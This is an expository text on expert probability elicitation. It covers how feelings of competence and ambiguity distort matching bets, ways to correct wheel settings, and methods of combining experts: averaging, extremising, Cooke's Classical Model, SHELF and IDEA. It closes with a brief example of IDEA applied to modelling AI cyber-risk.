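People who feel knowledgeable about a subject may prefer to bet on their own guess even when they think it is probably wrong. Heath and Tversky asked 108 students open questions about the future, such as which film would win the Oscar for best picture, where even a good guess will probably be wrong. When students gave their guess less than a 50% chance, they preferred betting on it to a lottery with the same chance of winning 61% of the time if they rated their knowledge of the subject high, and 36% of the time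 if they rated it low.

### The expert study

The fourth experiment compared people's strong and weak subjects. Among 110 psychology students, Heath and Tversky found 25 who rated themselves above the midpoint of a nine-point scale on politics and below it on football, or the reverse. Of these, 12 who knew politics and 11 who knew football took part. Each student predicted 20 football games and the winners of 20 state contests in the presidential election, giving a probability for every prediction. Their pay depended on their Brier scores, so they had a reason to state these probabilities carefully.

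In a later session, each student ranked 20 sets of three bets. Each set had one bet on a prediction in the student's strong field, one on a prediction in the weak field, and one on a box of numbered chips. All three had the same chance of winning according to the student's own probabilities. The students knew they would actually play bets they ranked first or second, mostly the first.

| Bet | Ranked first | Average rank | Would have won |
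|---|---|---|---|
| Strong field | 56% | 1.64 | 60% |
| Chance | 21% | 2.12 | 69% |
| Weak field | 23% | 2.23 | 64% |

The students most liked betting on their strong field, but those bets would have won least often. They would have won about 13% less by always betting on that field than by betting on the chips (Heath and Tversky put the loss at 15%). The chips won 69% of the time because that was the average probability the students had stated, so the students were overconfident by nine percentage points in their strong field and five in their weak one.

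These "experts" were only 23 undergraduates who said they followed politics or football. The study is good evidence about how feeling knowledgeable affects bets, but it provides little evidence about the accuracy of people who forecast elections for a living.

### Credit, blame and hidden beliefs

Heath and Tversky explain the preference by the credit and blame that people expect from a bet, in addition to the money. Someone who knows politics can take credit for a correct prediction and describe a wrong one as an upset, while someone who knows nothing about it gets no credit for a lucky guess and looks ignorant after a wrong one. A lottery falls between these cases because nobody deserves much credit or blame for drawing a chip.

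This also covers Ellsberg's unknown urn, whose contents somebody could know but the player does not. Shawn Curley, Frank Yates and Richard Abrams found that people avoided such an urn more strongly when they expected others to see what was in it. Heath and Tversky gave 184 people a choice between two ways to win $5. They could guess correctly whether a randomly chosen stock would go up tomorrow, or whether it had gone up yesterday, without checking the paper. The two guesses are about equally hard, but 67% preferred tomorrow. Yesterday's price was already in the newspaper, so a wrong guess about it would have been more embarrassing.

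A sceptic could argue that the bets reveal people's real beliefs and that the stated probabilities are wrong. For example, a student who says 70% about politics may really feel 80% sure. Heath and Tversky reply that people would then be less overconfident in their strong field, but they were more overconfident there. Their reply isn't decisive, because a student who was overconfident at 70% could privately be even more overconfident at 80%.

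Their fifth experiment is harder to explain away. They asked 68 Stanford students for the lowest price at which they would give up various bets, each of which paid $15 if a statement was true. Nobody had to state a probability. Different students priced the two sides of each question, with these median prices for two of the questions:

| Bet | Price if more | Price if less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
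| Whether more or less than 85% of Stanford undergraduates get campus housing | $7.50 | $10 | $17.50 |
| Whether more or less than 70% of undergraduates at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas do | $3 | $7 | $10 |

Anyone who held both bets on the same university would receive $15 unless the figure was exactly 85% or 70%. The students valued the pair about Stanford at $17.50 and the pair about Las Vegas at $10. Being surer about Stanford could explain a high price for one bet, but it should have lowered the price of the other. Across all 12 pairs of questions, bets on familiar subjects averaged $7.12, nearly 20% more than the $5.96 average for unfamiliar ones. Bets on a coin toss averaged $7.

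### Skill, control and where the ambiguity comes from

People who feel competent at something often also have some control over the result. Adam Goodie and Diana Young therefore dispute the competence hypothesis and suggest that people like bets whose odds they could improve with practice. An earlier experiment by William Howell fits either view. To win, people had to hit a target with a dart and also get the right result on a roulette wheel. When the overall chance of winning was the same, 87% of their choices favoured games in which more of the uncertainty came from the dart.

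Klein, Cerully and colleagues (2010), in *Ability, chance, and ambiguity aversion*, tried to separate these influences. In their first experiment, 47 students imagined choosing between a computer draw and a pop culture quiz as a way to win $100. The draw gave a 70% chance of winning. Students at the university generally thought they knew pop culture well, but a computer would pick either an easy set of questions, which 90% of students could answer perfectly, or a hard set, which 50% could. The average was also 70%, yet 33 of the 47 chose the draw. Students who feel competent may therefore still avoid an uncertain bet when luck decides how hard it will be.

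In the next experiment, Klein and colleagues offered a real $5 prize to 153 students who had taken ten short tests. The researchers told them all, whatever their true results, that they had averaged 60%. The students could then play a game of pure chance or take one of two quizzes of ten more questions, winning if they got at least 60% right. One quiz had a question from each subject. For the other, a computer chose questions in a way that might favour the student's best or worst subjects. In all, 58% of students chose the first quiz, 26% the second and about 16% the game of chance. Students made similar choices for an imaginary person with the same scores, who would get the credit instead of them.

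In the third experiment, 250 students chose between a game of pure chance and one that depended on spotting spelling mistakes, with a $10 prize, and 63% preferred the spelling game. Of these, 109 chose to compete against the average of all earlier players and 48 against one unknown player.

Klein and colleagues conclude that people prefer skill to chance and, separately, prefer less ambiguity. The preference for skill seems well supported, but their tests for ambiguity among the skill games don't rule out that students chose the game they thought they were most likely to win. The experimenter told students that their chances in the balanced quiz were high, which may be why they picked it. Similarly, someone slightly better than average at spelling is more likely to beat the average than to beat a single stranger, who might be very good. Students who expected higher scores were also more likely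 to choose the skill games, which suggests that some were picking the best odds.

Benoît and colleagues measured how a wish for control affects the matching mechanism. They recruited 610 students in Amsterdam and Munich and asked how likely each was to finish in the top half on a logic quiz. Some students faced the ordinary mechanism, which gave them either a bet on their quiz result or a bet on a random device. The others got either a bet on their quiz result or a bet on how well they had remembered strings of digits in an earlier task, which the researchers adjusted to give the required chance of winning. Both of these bets depended on the students' own skill, so they had no reason to inflate their answers to gain control.

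Students reported an average chance of 64.2% with the ordinary mechanism and 54.5% with the modified one. The true average has to be close to 50%, so most of the apparent overconfidence came from the choice of bets.

A small change to the earlier formula for the matching mechanism shows why. Let p be the person's real belief and r the report, and suppose that winning through one's own performance is worth an extra fraction C of the prize. That kind of win has probability rp, so the total value is

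rp(1 + C) + (1 − r²)/2,

which is highest when r = p(1 + C). The two averages imply that C is about 0.18. If the same applied to an expert who believed Rivera had a 65% chance of winning, the report would be about 77%.

The finding about quiz bets probably would not apply in full to an expert's election forecast, which is less personal than a quiz score. But someone who has publicly predicted a Rivera victory may well see a bet on Rivera as a bet on themselves. In a second experiment, Benoît and colleagues found that people enjoyed betting that they had done well but disliked betting that they had done badly, even when they had tried their best on the quiz.

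### Events that seem knowable and events that seem random

The competence effect makes a person's bets depart from their stated probability, but the kind of uncertainty they perceive changes the stated probability itself. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, found that people give probabilities closer to 0 or 1 when an event seems knowable in principle (epistemic uncertainty), like the answer to a trivia question, than when it seems random (aleatory uncertainty), like a coin toss. Most events seem to involve some of each.

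A small change in wording can shift people's probability judgments. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked some basketball fans how likely the Chicago Bulls were to beat the Detroit Pistons on March 21, and the average answer was 72%. Other fans were asked about the same game after reading that the teams would play on three dates, including March 21, and their average was 63%. Thinking of the game as one of several presumably reminded them that the better team sometimes loses.

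In a larger study, 150 college basketball fans gave probabilities for 28 games in the first round of the 2015 national tournament, then rated how knowable or random some of the results were. For each extra point towards "knowable" on a seven-point scale, a fan's probabilities were 3.7 percentage points further from 50%. All the fans saw the same official rankings, so the difference probably wasn't due to only some of them knowing which team was favoured.

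To find out where the effect arises, Tannenbaum and colleagues asked people how strong the two sides were as well as how likely each was to win. They then fitted the formula

odds of A beating B = (strength of A / strength of B)ᵏ,

where k is how strongly a person's probability responds to a difference in strength. Suppose an expert rates Rivera's campaign at 100 and the challenger's at 73. The expert will give Rivera about 58% if k is 1, 65% if k is 2 and 72% if k is 3. Two experts can therefore agree entirely about the campaigns and still be 14 points apart, because one thinks elections follow from such things and the other thinks they are partly luck.

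Tannenbaum and colleagues asked about 200 people to each answer questions on six of 12 subjects. People rated questions about the size of oceans and American states as highly knowable and questions about soccer and football as mostly random. Subjects rated more knowable had a higher average k, with a correlation of 0.88. In another study, about 200 people judged which of two American cities had been warmer, either on average over the past year or on one arbitrary day. The value of k was 2.17 for the year and 1.53 for the day. That difference is reasonable, since the city that is usually warmer can easily be the colder one on a given day.

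A change in k is harder to defend when the question stays the same. In one study, 100 students predicted whether an X or an O would appear next on a screen before they judged temperatures in different cities. Half were told to look for a pattern, and the rest were told that the order was random. Those who had looked for patterns then gave weather probabilities 2.9 points further from 50% than the others did. This evidence is weaker than that from the other studies, because the standard error was 1.6 points and the two groups did not differ reliably in how knowable they rated the weather.

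Seeing an event as knowable did not reliably change people's Brier scores, and they picked the right side about as often. But their probabilities separated events that happened from events that didn't more sharply, and were less well calibrated. The more extreme probabilities improved forecasts on easy questions, where people tend to be too cautious, and made them worse on hard ones.

The wheel does not correct this, because an expert who exaggerates how knowable an election is can believe the exaggerated probability and bet on it too. An interviewer who suspects overconfidence could instead ask about Rivera as one of ten governors in similar races, which should have much the same effect as mentioning the Bulls' other games.

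### How far a matching probability can miss

Heath and Tversky give some idea of the size of the competence effect, because they repeated their first experiment with lotteries six percentage points better or worse than the student's stated probability. When students were 75% sure, they bet on their own answer 70% of the time, even though the lottery had an 81% chance of winning. Most would therefore have set a probability wheel above 81%. When they were 50% sure, they chose the lottery 52% of the time, even though it had only a 44% chance of winning, so the typical wheel setting would have been about 44%.

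Together with the ten-point gap that Benoît and colleagues found, this suggests that differences of five to ten points are not unusual. An expert on state politics who says 65% for Rivera might stop the wheel at 70% or 75%. A national pundit who has barely followed the race might also say 65% but stop the wheel at 55% or 60%. These figures are guesses based on experiments on students, and professional forecasters who often bet may show smaller gaps.

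If the stated probability and the wheel setting differ, there is no particular reason to treat the wheel setting as the true figure. For an expert who feels sure of the subject, the stated probability is probably the better choice. In the expert study, the stated probabilities were already nine points too high in the strong field, and a higher wheel setting would have increased the error.

Unlikely events may produce the opposite error. Wakker explains that people distinguish less well between levels of likelihood when the probabilities are unknown, so their matching probabilities bunch towards the middle. This lowers the matching probability for likely events, as ambiguity aversion also does. For unlikely events it raises the matching probability, which partly cancels the effect of ambiguity aversion or even reverses the usual preference for known probabilities. In an experiment by Parayre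 and Kahneman, 74% of people preferred to bet on a box in which anywhere from 0 to 15% of the balls were winners, while 12% preferred a box with exactly 7.5%. But people also tended to judge small vague chances as more likely than small exact ones, so their choice may not reflect a liking for ambiguity itself.

Many experiments do not correct for people's attitudes towards ambiguity. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), for instance, measured how confident people were in their own estimates by comparing bets on those estimates with lotteries. It lists neutrality towards ambiguity as its "most substantial assumption".

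### Corrections

The simplest correction is to have the expert match both sides of the question. Suppose the expert stops the wheel at 60% for "Rivera wins" and, some time later, at 30% for "Rivera does not win". The total is 90%, ten points short of 100%. If the expert's dislike of ambiguity lowers both settings by the same amount, the analyst should add five points to each, which gives Rivera 65%. If it lowers both in the same proportion, the analyst should divide 60 by 90, which gives 67%. The two methods give similar results unless the gap is large or one side is very unlikely.

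However, the settings can total 100% and still be wrong. An expert who believes Rivera has a 65% chance of winning, and has already predicted a win, may prefer betting on that prediction to betting against it, and so stop at 72% for a win and 28% for a loss. In Heath and Tversky's first experiment, students chose a bet against their own answer over a lottery with an equal chance of winning only 40.5% of the time. It therefore seems wise not to ask experts who will win before using the wheel.

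Bunching towards the middle can also leave the total at 100%. If someone believes 95% and 5% but stops the wheel at 86% and 14%, the sum gives no hint of a problem. To detect it, the analyst needs at least three outcomes. One simple approach assumes that every setting m follows the rule

m = c + sp,

where p is the expert's belief, s is how strongly the setting responds to that belief, and c moves all the settings up or down. For Rivera, the analyst asks about a comfortable win, a narrow win and no win, and then about each pair of these outcomes.

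| Bet on | Wheel setting |
|---|---|
| Comfortable win | 26% |
| Narrow win | 38% |
| No win | 34% |
| Either kind of win | 58% |
| Comfortable win or no win | 54% |
| Narrow win or no win | 66% |

The beliefs behind the three single outcomes must add up to 1, so those settings add up to 3c + s. The beliefs behind the three pairs must add up to 2, so those settings add up to 3c + 2s. The totals here are 0.98 and 1.78. Subtracting one from the other gives s = 0.80, and it follows that c = 0.06. The corrected probability of a Rivera win is

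(0.58 − 0.06) / 0.80 = 0.65.

Matching only a win and no win would have given totals of 58% for a Rivera win and 34% for no win. These add up to 92%, and adding half of the missing eight points to the 58% would have corrected Rivera's chance to just 62%.

Random error can easily cancel out the extra accuracy. If the error in each setting has a standard deviation of five points, the error in the estimate of s has a standard deviation of about 12 points, which is far too large for a single election. An analyst who plans to consult the same expert often could average s and c over many questions. These should all be about politics, since the expert may feel quite differently about betting on football. The rule also assumes that the expert feels the same about betting on a Rivera win as on a loss, so it won't correct for a wish to bet on one's own prediction.

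To address that problem, an analyst could borrow the idea behind Benoît and colleagues' modified mechanism and replace the wheel with another bet on the expert's judgment. Suppose the expert called eight of the last ten governors' races correctly. The alternative to a bet on Rivera could be a bet on one of those ten races, drawn at random. It would pay only if the expert called that race correctly and a second device with a 75% chance also came up. The chance of winning is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, and the analyst can vary it by adjusting the second device. The expert is then betting on their own judgment whichever option they choose. But the chance of winning can never exceed 80%, and the bet is much harder to explain than an orange and blue wheel.

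## Combining the probabilities of several experts

Five experts have studied the Rivera race, and their probabilities that the governor will win are 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 80%. A client who needs a single number can compute one from the five with a formula, or bring the experts together to discuss the race and ask them to agree on one. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, calls the first method mathematical aggregation, or pooling, and the second behavioural aggregation.

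### Two averages

The simple average of the five probabilities is 66%. The other common average uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

L = ln[p / (1 − p)].

The five experts' log-odds are 0.20, 0.41, 0.62, 0.85 and 1.39, with a mean of 0.69. This mean corresponds to odds of about 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67%.

The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds matters more when an expert is nearly certain. If one expert says 50% and another says 99%, the simple average is 74.5% and the log-odds average is 91%. If the second expert then says 99.9%, the simple average hardly moves, but the log-odds average rises to 97%. That rise is reasonable if the expert has evidence strong enough to justify odds about ten times as high, but not if they only meant "very sure". An answer of 100% has infinite log-odds, so it makes the log-odds average 100% unless another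 expert says 0%.

### Pushing the average outward

Some analysts then multiply the average log-odds by a number above 1, which moves the pooled probability further from 50%. This is called extremising. With a multiplier of 1.5, the five experts' average of 0.69 becomes 1.04, and the pooled probability that Rivera wins rises from 67% to 74%.

The result is more confident than four of the five experts, which can be right if they know different things. Suppose two experts start from even odds. One sees a private poll that doubles the odds of a Rivera win, and the other sees fundraising figures that also double them. Each says 2 to 1, or 67%. If the poll and the fundraising figures are independent evidence, someone who knew about both would say 4 to 1, or 80%, but averaging the experts' probabilities gives 67%. If both experts had seen the same poll instead, 67% would be correct, and answering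 80% would count the poll twice.

In this simple model, the right multiplier for five experts who start from even odds is 1 if they all have the same evidence and 5 if their evidence is entirely separate. A multiplier of 5 would give Rivera a 97% chance. Choosing 1.5 treats most of the evidence as shared, which is plausible for people who read the same polls.

However, the experts on Rivera probably did not start from even odds. If they all started from the 68% rate at which incumbents win in the region, their average of 67% means that their own evidence was, on balance, slightly bad for the governor. Let L₀ be the log-odds of the shared starting point and Lᵢ those of each expert. If the experts' evidence is entirely separate, the combined log-odds are

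L₀ + Σ(Lᵢ − L₀) = 0.75 + (3.46 − 3.77) = 0.44,

or 61%. Pushing the average up to 74% would have moved it in the wrong direction. An analyst who wants to extremise should therefore ask what base rate the experts started from and push away from that. With a multiplier of 1.5, this gives 66%.

Extremising also makes overconfidence worse. If all five experts say 90%, a multiplier of 1.5 turns this into 96%. If events that such a panel puts at 90% happen only 80% of the time, the error adds 0.027 to the expected Brier score, compared with 0.01 for the plain average. The safest way to choose a multiplier is to see which one would have worked best on many earlier questions answered by similar panels. Without such a record, there is a good case for using the plain average.

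### Averaging distributions

When the question is about a quantity, such as Rivera's share of the vote, each expert can give a probability distribution. The usual pool averages the probabilities they give to each range of values. Averaging their percentiles instead can give very poor results, as Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) show in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. If one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6. Neither expert thinks the value is likely to be there, and the pooled range is as narrow as each of theirs even though they disagree completely.

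Averaging best guesses has a similar problem, because a few very high guesses can pull the average up. In an exercise on food poisoning at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their pooled distribution was close to 200. An expert with a high guess and a wide range has much less effect on the median of a pooled distribution than on an average of medians.

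Across 570 such forecasts, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians produced errors 1.46 times as large as using the median of an equally weighted pool of distributions. (These are geometric means, so a few huge errors do not dominate the comparison.)

In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (2026), Roger Cooke argues that point estimates from several experts should not be averaged. Extreme errors are so common in real point forecasts that the average may never converge, however many people contribute. Adding experts or diversifying the panel then makes the average worse, whereas both help when the experts give probability distributions.

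This warning applies to quantities that experts can misestimate by a factor of a hundred, and matters much less for the probability of a single event. Nobody can give Rivera more than a 100% chance, so one extreme answer among five can move the simple average by at most 20 percentage points.

### Cooke's Classical Model

All these averages weight each expert equally. Cooke's Classical Model, developed in the 1980s and early 1990s, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The analyst writes calibration questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts do not. For Rivera, the questions could be about turnout in next month's primaries or the governor's approval rating in a poll that is not out yet. The experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each calibration question and each question the client cares about.

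These percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. In the long run, a well-calibrated expert's true answers fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the two scores that follow from this. For M calibration questions, let sₖ be the share of true answers in interval k and pₖ the share that should be there. The analyst computes

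D = 2M Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ).

The statistical accuracy score, C, is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as D. This is roughly how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. C is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a very poor one.

An expert could do well on this score with very wide ranges, so a second score measures how concentrated the distributions are. If rₖ is the share of the question's whole range that interval k covers, the information score for that question is

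I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ),

and the analyst averages it over the calibration questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15, and percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. The score is not simply a measure of width, though. Percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, because nearly half of the probability is packed between 15 and 17.

The weight of expert i is proportional to the product of the two scores:

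wᵢ = CᵢIᵢ / Σ CⱼIⱼ.

The analyst may also set a cut-off for C and give no weight to experts who fall below it. Suppose three experts, Adams, Baker and Chen, answer ten calibration questions.

| Expert | True answers in each interval | C | I | C × I | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 64% |
| Baker | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.47 | 36% |
| Chen | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 2.0 | 0.0036 | 0.3% |

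Chen gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten answers fell outside them. One expert's information score is rarely more than a few times another's, while the calibration score, C, can differ by a factor of hundreds, so C largely determines the weights.

The experts also give percentiles for Rivera's share of the vote in a two-candidate race. Adams gives 46%, 51% and 56%. The method spreads each expert's probability evenly between neighbouring percentiles, so Adams's probability that Rivera gets less than half the vote is 0.05 + 0.45 × 4/5 = 0.41, which leaves a 59% chance that Rivera wins. Baker's percentiles of 48%, 51% and 54% imply a 65% chance, and Chen's 50%, 52% and 54% imply 95%. Rivera's combined chance of winning is 73% with equal weights and 61% with the Classical Model's weights.

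The example is about vote share because analysts have used the method almost entirely for quantities. A version for yes-or-no events exists, but it needs many more calibration questions, and the standard software, Excalibur, doesn't include it.

Adams gets nearly twice Baker's weight, which is less justified than it looks. Hanea and Nane describe two experts with these same patterns of answers, who gave identical ranges on every question. Their scores differed only because the lower-scoring expert's median was exactly right on four questions. The method counts a true answer that equals the median as falling below it, so four exactly correct medians cut the score from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good and not reading much into differences above that level, but the weights still depend on the exact scores.

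The cut-off makes the weights even less equal. The analyst can try several cut-offs, treat each resulting pool as another expert, and keep the pool with the highest product of C and I on the calibration questions. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. A variant called item weights uses each expert's information score on the question at hand instead of their average score, so an expert who gives a wide range on one question gets less weight on that question.

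### Do performance weights help?

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies done since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions. Nobody could check the answers to most of the questions the clients cared about, so the researchers set the weights using about 80% of the calibration questions in a study, tested the pool on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split.

Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, measured by the product of statistical accuracy and information. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in five million. But the whole gain came from narrower distributions. The average statistical accuracy on the held-back questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Both are good scores, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. Performance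 weights therefore suit a client who wants narrower ranges more than one who mainly fears being surprised.

The results depend a good deal on whether the test questions were held back when setting the weights. Hanea and Nane scored pools on the same questions used to set the weights, in 63 studies with at least ten calibration questions each. Performance weights had clearly better statistical accuracy in 51% of the studies, and equal weights in only 8%. Part of that advantage probably came from fitting the weights to the questions, although the two collections of studies are not the same.

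The held-back tests have weaknesses too. With ten calibration questions, each test uses only two, and the weights can be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, eight experts received weight in at least one of the 560 ways of choosing the questions that set the weights. Seven of those eight each had all the weight in some cases and none in others. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the general method but not the particular weights a study produces. O'Hagan adds that the tests check predictions for calibration questions, while the client wants answers to different questions.

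Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts really differ in skill. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers, and repeated this 1,000 times per study. If experts differed only by luck, real panels should look like shuffled ones. But in 42 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was above the middle of the shuffled results, often far above it. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the differences could be due to luck alone in about a fifth of the studies.

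They conclude from this that equal weights cannot be as good as performance weights. But equal weights can do just as well when experts differ in skill and ten questions are too few to tell who is better, because averaging everyone avoids the risk of giving the most weight to the wrong person.

The best evidence on point forecasts comes from the same 49 studies. Averaging the experts' medians gave an error 1.65 times as large as that of the pool with item weights, and 1.46 times as large as that of the equally weighted pool. Most of the improvement over averaging medians therefore came from asking experts for distributions and pooling them, which requires no calibration questions.

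### Calibration questions that move together

The formula for statistical accuracy assumes that the calibration questions are independent. Suppose all ten questions about Rivera's state concern turnout in different counties, and a snowstorm keeps voters at home across the state. Turnout may then fall below an expert's ranges in all ten counties, even if the ranges were sensible, and the formula would treat what is really one mistake as ten independent ones.

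Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, works out how much this matters. If related questions inflate the random variation by a factor δ, called the design effect, then N questions contain about as much information as

N / δ

independent ones. Calleo estimated δ for three published studies whose questions covered the same kinds of quantity in several regions and periods. In a study of political violence, 21 questions were worth about 11 independent ones. In a study of terrorism and conflict, 18 were worth about 13, and in one on oil and economic growth, 20 were worth about 11. These estimates depend on assumptions about how far the shared shocks reach. Under other reasonable assumptions, the 21 questions were worth anywhere from 8 to 15.

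The simplest correction is to divide D by δ before looking up the score. If δ is 1.8 for the ten questions that Adams, Baker and Chen answered, Chen's score rises from 0.0018 to 0.039, because six misses on related questions are weaker evidence of overconfidence than six misses on unrelated questions. The scores of Adams and Baker rise to 0.92 and 0.65. The weights become 52%, 44% and 4%, and Rivera's chance of winning rises from 61% to 63%.

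In simulations with 30 moderately related questions, the uncorrected score fell below 0.05 for 26% of perfectly calibrated experts, instead of the correct 5%. Calleo also recalculated the weights in 45 published studies. With a design effect of only 1.25, more than 5% of the total weight moved in 29% of the studies, and with a design effect of 2 this happened in 44%.

In the simulations, however, fairer scores did not produce better forecasts. The uncorrected method scored every expert too low, but it lowered the scores of badly calibrated experts the most, and its pooled forecasts were as accurate as the corrected method's or slightly better. The cut-off had a larger effect. On new questions, performance weights without a cut-off reduced the forecasting error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights, while weights with the best-scoring cut-off reduced it little or not at all. The experts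 were artificial, but the result is a reason to be wary of a study that gives one expert all the weight.

Calleo lists two older criticisms, made by Robert Clemen and Franco Flandoli, among others. The weights are sensitive to the choice of calibration questions, and the statistical accuracy score, unlike the Brier score, is not a proper scoring rule (one that always favours honesty). Hanea and Nane reply that the weights do reward honesty as the number of questions grows very large, provided there is a cut-off above zero. Panels, however, usually answer only ten to twenty questions.

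### SHELF

The Classical Model doesn't require the experts to speak to each other. If one of the five experts on Rivera has seen a private poll, the weights can make that expert count for more, but the other four won't learn the poll's results. SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, relies on discussion. Gosling (2018) describes a group that shares information under a facilitator's guidance until it reaches a consensus.

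O'Hagan, who helped develop the procedure, explains it using a workshop he ran in 2014 for a British government project on the demand for health care. Five experts, including an epidemiologist and a director of public health, judged how many long-term illnesses there would be in 2035 among people aged 85 and over.

Before a workshop, the organisers recruit four to eight experts and put the relevant evidence into a dossier, so that nobody relies only on the studies they happen to remember. The experts train on a practice question and agree on an exact definition of the quantity they will estimate. Each expert then privately writes down a range outside which they would be very surprised to find the true value, followed by their median and quartiles.

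The facilitator reveals all the answers and asks the experts to explain their differences by pointing to evidence in the dossier. The group then tries to agree on a single distribution that describes what a rational, impartial observer would think after hearing the arguments, even if the members' own views differ. For Rivera, the expert who said 80% might describe the private poll, and the one who said 55% might explain why its sample was poor. The group could then settle on a distribution for the vote share that gives Rivera a 68% chance.

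Discussion lets experts share their separate evidence directly, whereas extremising tries to account for it by guesswork. But a junior expert may defer to a senior one, a loud one may dominate, and the wish to agree can produce a distribution that is too narrow. The quality of the result therefore depends heavily on the facilitator, who has to prevent these problems. The SHELF website suggests that an untrained facilitator could do a competent job by following the documentation carefully, but O'Hagan says that a workshop needs an experienced one.

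He also asks whose opinion the final distribution represents. A pooled distribution is nobody's belief, and a negotiated one may be a compromise that no member of the group would have chosen alone.

### IDEA and the Australian defence study

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the discussion but doesn't require agreement. The experts first study the question and give private estimates, using the interval questions described earlier. They then see how their answers compare with everyone else's, discuss the reasons with a facilitator, and privately estimate again. The analyst combines the second set of answers, usually with equal weights. The expert who started at 80% for Rivera can move to 75% or stay at 80% without having to persuade anyone.

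In *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues describe how the Australian Department of Defence used IDEA with the Classical Model in 2017 to estimate how many aircraft of a type it was thinking of buying would be lost in service. Twenty people completed both rounds, answering 17 questions about the aircraft and 15 calibration questions, one of which turned out to duplicate another.

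In the first round, each expert's ranges for the 14 usable calibration questions, adjusted to a 90% level, should have contained about 13 of the true answers. The median expert's ranges contained five, or 36%. When the researchers pooled the experts' distributions with equal weights, the pooled ranges contained 13. Different experts had been overconfident in different places, so the pool covered values that individual experts had wrongly ruled out. The pooled ranges were about twice as wide as a typical expert's.

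The discussion improved the calibration of eight of the nine experts whose answers counted, and they typically captured two or three more true answers in the second round. It changed the equally weighted pool very little because the pool was already well calibrated.

Performance weights narrowed the pooled ranges without excluding any of the 13 correct answers. But the researchers tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, so some of the improvement may not be real. After the second round, two of the four weighted pools had lower statistical accuracy than the equally weighted pool.

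The scoring could also puzzle a client. With 14 questions, a pool gets the highest possible statistical accuracy only if two true answers fall outside its 90% ranges. The pools had only one answer outside and lost 28% of the maximum score, although many clients would prefer fewer misses.

The study excluded 11 of its 20 participants because they had seen at least one of the calibration answers. The questionnaire included links to the sources of the answers and told people not to open them, but some thought the links were recommended reading. Hemming and colleagues found that excluding these 11 people did not substantially change the pooled answers about the aircraft, but the 36% figure still comes from only nine people answering 14 questions.

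### What the protocols cost

O'Hagan says nobody knows which of the leading protocols is most accurate. A fair test would need to assign many real experts at random to different protocols and ask them questions in their own field whose answers would later become known. For now, the choice depends mostly on the question, the experts and the budget.

| Protocol | What it needs | Where it fits best |
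|---|---|---|
| Classical Model | At least 10 to 15 calibration questions, an analyst who knows statistics, and often an interview with each expert | Many numerical questions in a field with fresh data, where experts probably differ in skill |
| SHELF | An evidence dossier, a skilled facilitator, and experts who can spend a day together and will listen to each other | A few important quantities, with the relevant knowledge split between specialisms |
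| IDEA | Two rounds of answers, a facilitated discussion, and some way to show experts each other's answers | Events or quantities, with experts who are far apart or unlikely to agree |

Calibration questions are the main burden of the Classical Model, and they are hard to write. They should resemble the questions of interest in both subject and format. The Australian team first wrote its calibration questions as ratios, although the questions about the aircraft called for numbers of losses. This confused people, and the team had to add five more. Answering calibration questions also takes up the experts' time, and Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15 for a one-day workshop with up to 35 questions of interest. Working out what could serve as a calibration question does at least make the analyst specify exactly what is being asked.

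SHELF takes a lot of time for each quantity. Training, a practice question and a review of the dossier took up the whole morning of the 2014 workshop, and work on the quantity itself began at 2:15 pm. A model with 60 uncertain inputs would need weeks of such meetings.

IDEA can be cheaper because people can give their answers by email. Its first round alone, with equal weights, would have given the Australian department well-calibrated ranges using only a spreadsheet and some reminders. But the work still grows quickly with the number of questions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, used IDEA at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, to estimate how much AI could increase the damage from cyberattacks. They broke each type of attack into steps and asked experts how likely an attacker would be to succeed at each step with help from AI systems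 of about five levels of ability. One model could take up to a month of part-time work from people who understood both AI and computer security, so the team also tried using language models in place of the experts.

In each run of their simulation, Murray and colleagues used one randomly chosen expert's probabilities for all the steps of an attack. This keeps each expert's answers together, whereas averaging the experts' answers at each step can give a probability for the whole attack that none of them believes. Suppose one expert thinks the first step has a 90% chance of success and the second a 10% chance, and another thinks the reverse. Both believe that the whole attack has a 9% chance. Averaging their answers gives 50% for each step and so 25% for the attack, nearly three times what either believes.

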